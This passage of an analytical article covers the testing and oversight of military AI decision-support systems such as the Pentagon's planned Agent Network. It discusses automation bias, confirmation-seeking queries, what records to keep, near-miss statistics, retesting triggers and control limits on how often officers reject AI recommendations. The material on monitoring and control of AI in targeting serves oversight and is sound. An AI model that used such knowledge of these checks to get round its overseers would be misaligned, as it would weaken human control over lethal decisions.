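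Research on automation bias makes this plausible, but the witnesses warned about a type of failure. Their warnings don't establish what reviewers did in the Iran war.

The same article relays an example from Andrew Moore, Central Command's first AI adviser. An officer suspects that a house has a military use because a black pickup truck is parked nearby, and asks an AI for evidence to prove it. Within seconds the AI returns 15,000 apparently supporting items, but it may still be the wrong house. This can happen even if the AI invents nothing, because the officer asked for evidence that would confirm the suspicion.

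Many of the items may also come from the same original source. As a rough estimate, the formula for trials flown by the same crew implies that 15,000 items with a correlation of 0.2 between items carry about as much information as five independent ones. Testers could give officers some false suspicions and record whether the officers ask the AI for contrary evidence.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon plans to give AI more of this work. According to Young Journalists Club, the US military AI strategy of January 2026 includes Agent Network, a project to support battle management from planning operations to executing strikes. Because the strategy describes plans, it doesn't show what commanders already use.

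Richard and colleagues report that the Department's launch announcement in June 2026 promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. They distinguish three levels at which testers might try to keep that promise: the underlying model; the agent, which adds memory and tools to the model; and all the agents together with their operators and the organisation around them.

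Testers could evaluate the first two levels thoroughly and still learn little about how commanders would use the agents' options. Richard and colleagues point out that new agents change who decides what and who exchanges information with whom. An operational evaluation would therefore need real staffs with their usual workload, and a record of which options they chose and rejected. Testing at the first level is also unfinished, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026.

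It is unclear whether the Department has enough people for the oversight it has promised. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Department's central AI office had filled only three of its 10 responsible-AI posts by February 2026, according to Young Journalists Club. Other organisations also test military AI, so the figure does not measure the staff available for Agent Network. Directive 3000.09 may not require Agent Network to be retested, because its retesting rules cover weapons and Agent Network presents options to commanders.

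### What to record in service

A military force would need to decide what to record before fielding such a system, because investigators can't reconstruct an operator's reasons months later from a log of approvals.

| Record | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides and the reasons for them | Where operators think the AI is wrong | Operators also reject sound advice |
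| Time from recommendation to decision | Whether anyone had time to check | Staff may have discussed the target beforehand |
| Changes to software, memory, data sources, displays and rules | Which test article produced each result | People may not regard a new procedure as a change |
| Near misses | Failures that almost caused harm | Crews may hide mistakes that could bring punishment |

Near misses are valuable because they are more common than accidents. Suppose that one false track in 50 leads to a shootdown. The chance that the first ten all end harmlessly is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so a force that collected and shared reports of false tracks would probably have at least ten warnings before its first loss. The reports are useful only if they reach other units, as the case of the Patriot unit in Jordan shows.

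None of these records would reliably reveal cases where an operator approved a bad target and never found out. People outside the team could look for such errors by checking a random sample of approvals against later information. If 2% of approvals were wrong and the checkers could recognise the errors, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 150. Rejected targets are harder to check, because a force may never learn what was there.

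### When to test again

A system should be retested before it is used in combat after changes such as a new model, a new data source, or a change in who may approve a recommendation. Patriot's standby rule was also this kind of change, even though it did not alter the software. In an emergency, the test might be an hour in a simulator with one crew and a false alarm.

Gradual changes need a numerical limit. In this invented example, officers rejected 8% of an AI's recommendations during its operational test and now review 400 a week. If nothing has changed, they should reject about 32 a week, and the standard deviation, a measure of the ordinary variation around that figure, is:

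√(400 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 5.4

Factories often investigate when a result is more than three standard deviations from the expected value. Here that would mean investigating any week with fewer than 16 rejections or more than 48. The calculation assumes that the recommendations are independent, but those from one operation may resemble each other, so a force should check the limits against several ordinary weeks.

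If the number of times officers reject the AI's output falls to 10, the AI may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking it. To find out, the force could plant some errors and run a full test if the officers miss more of them than they used to. An attack on the wrong target should lead to a test immediately, as should a near miss that the operator didn't notice.

Someone also has to be obliged to act on the result. Richard and colleagues note that the authority to field a system usually lies outside the test organisation, with officials who also weigh operational need, cost and schedule. Exercises with Patriot had produced warnings for years, yet Army commanders declared it ready for war in 2003. A force could state in its original approval that an AI whose record exceeds an agreed limit loses certain powers until it passes a new test with operators, unless a named commander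 accepts the risk. The system needs to remain useful in its reduced role. Otherwise commanders would have to choose between safety and usefulness, as the Air Force did after the F-18 was lost. It made Patriot safer for friendly aircraft by leaving it almost unable to stop a missile.
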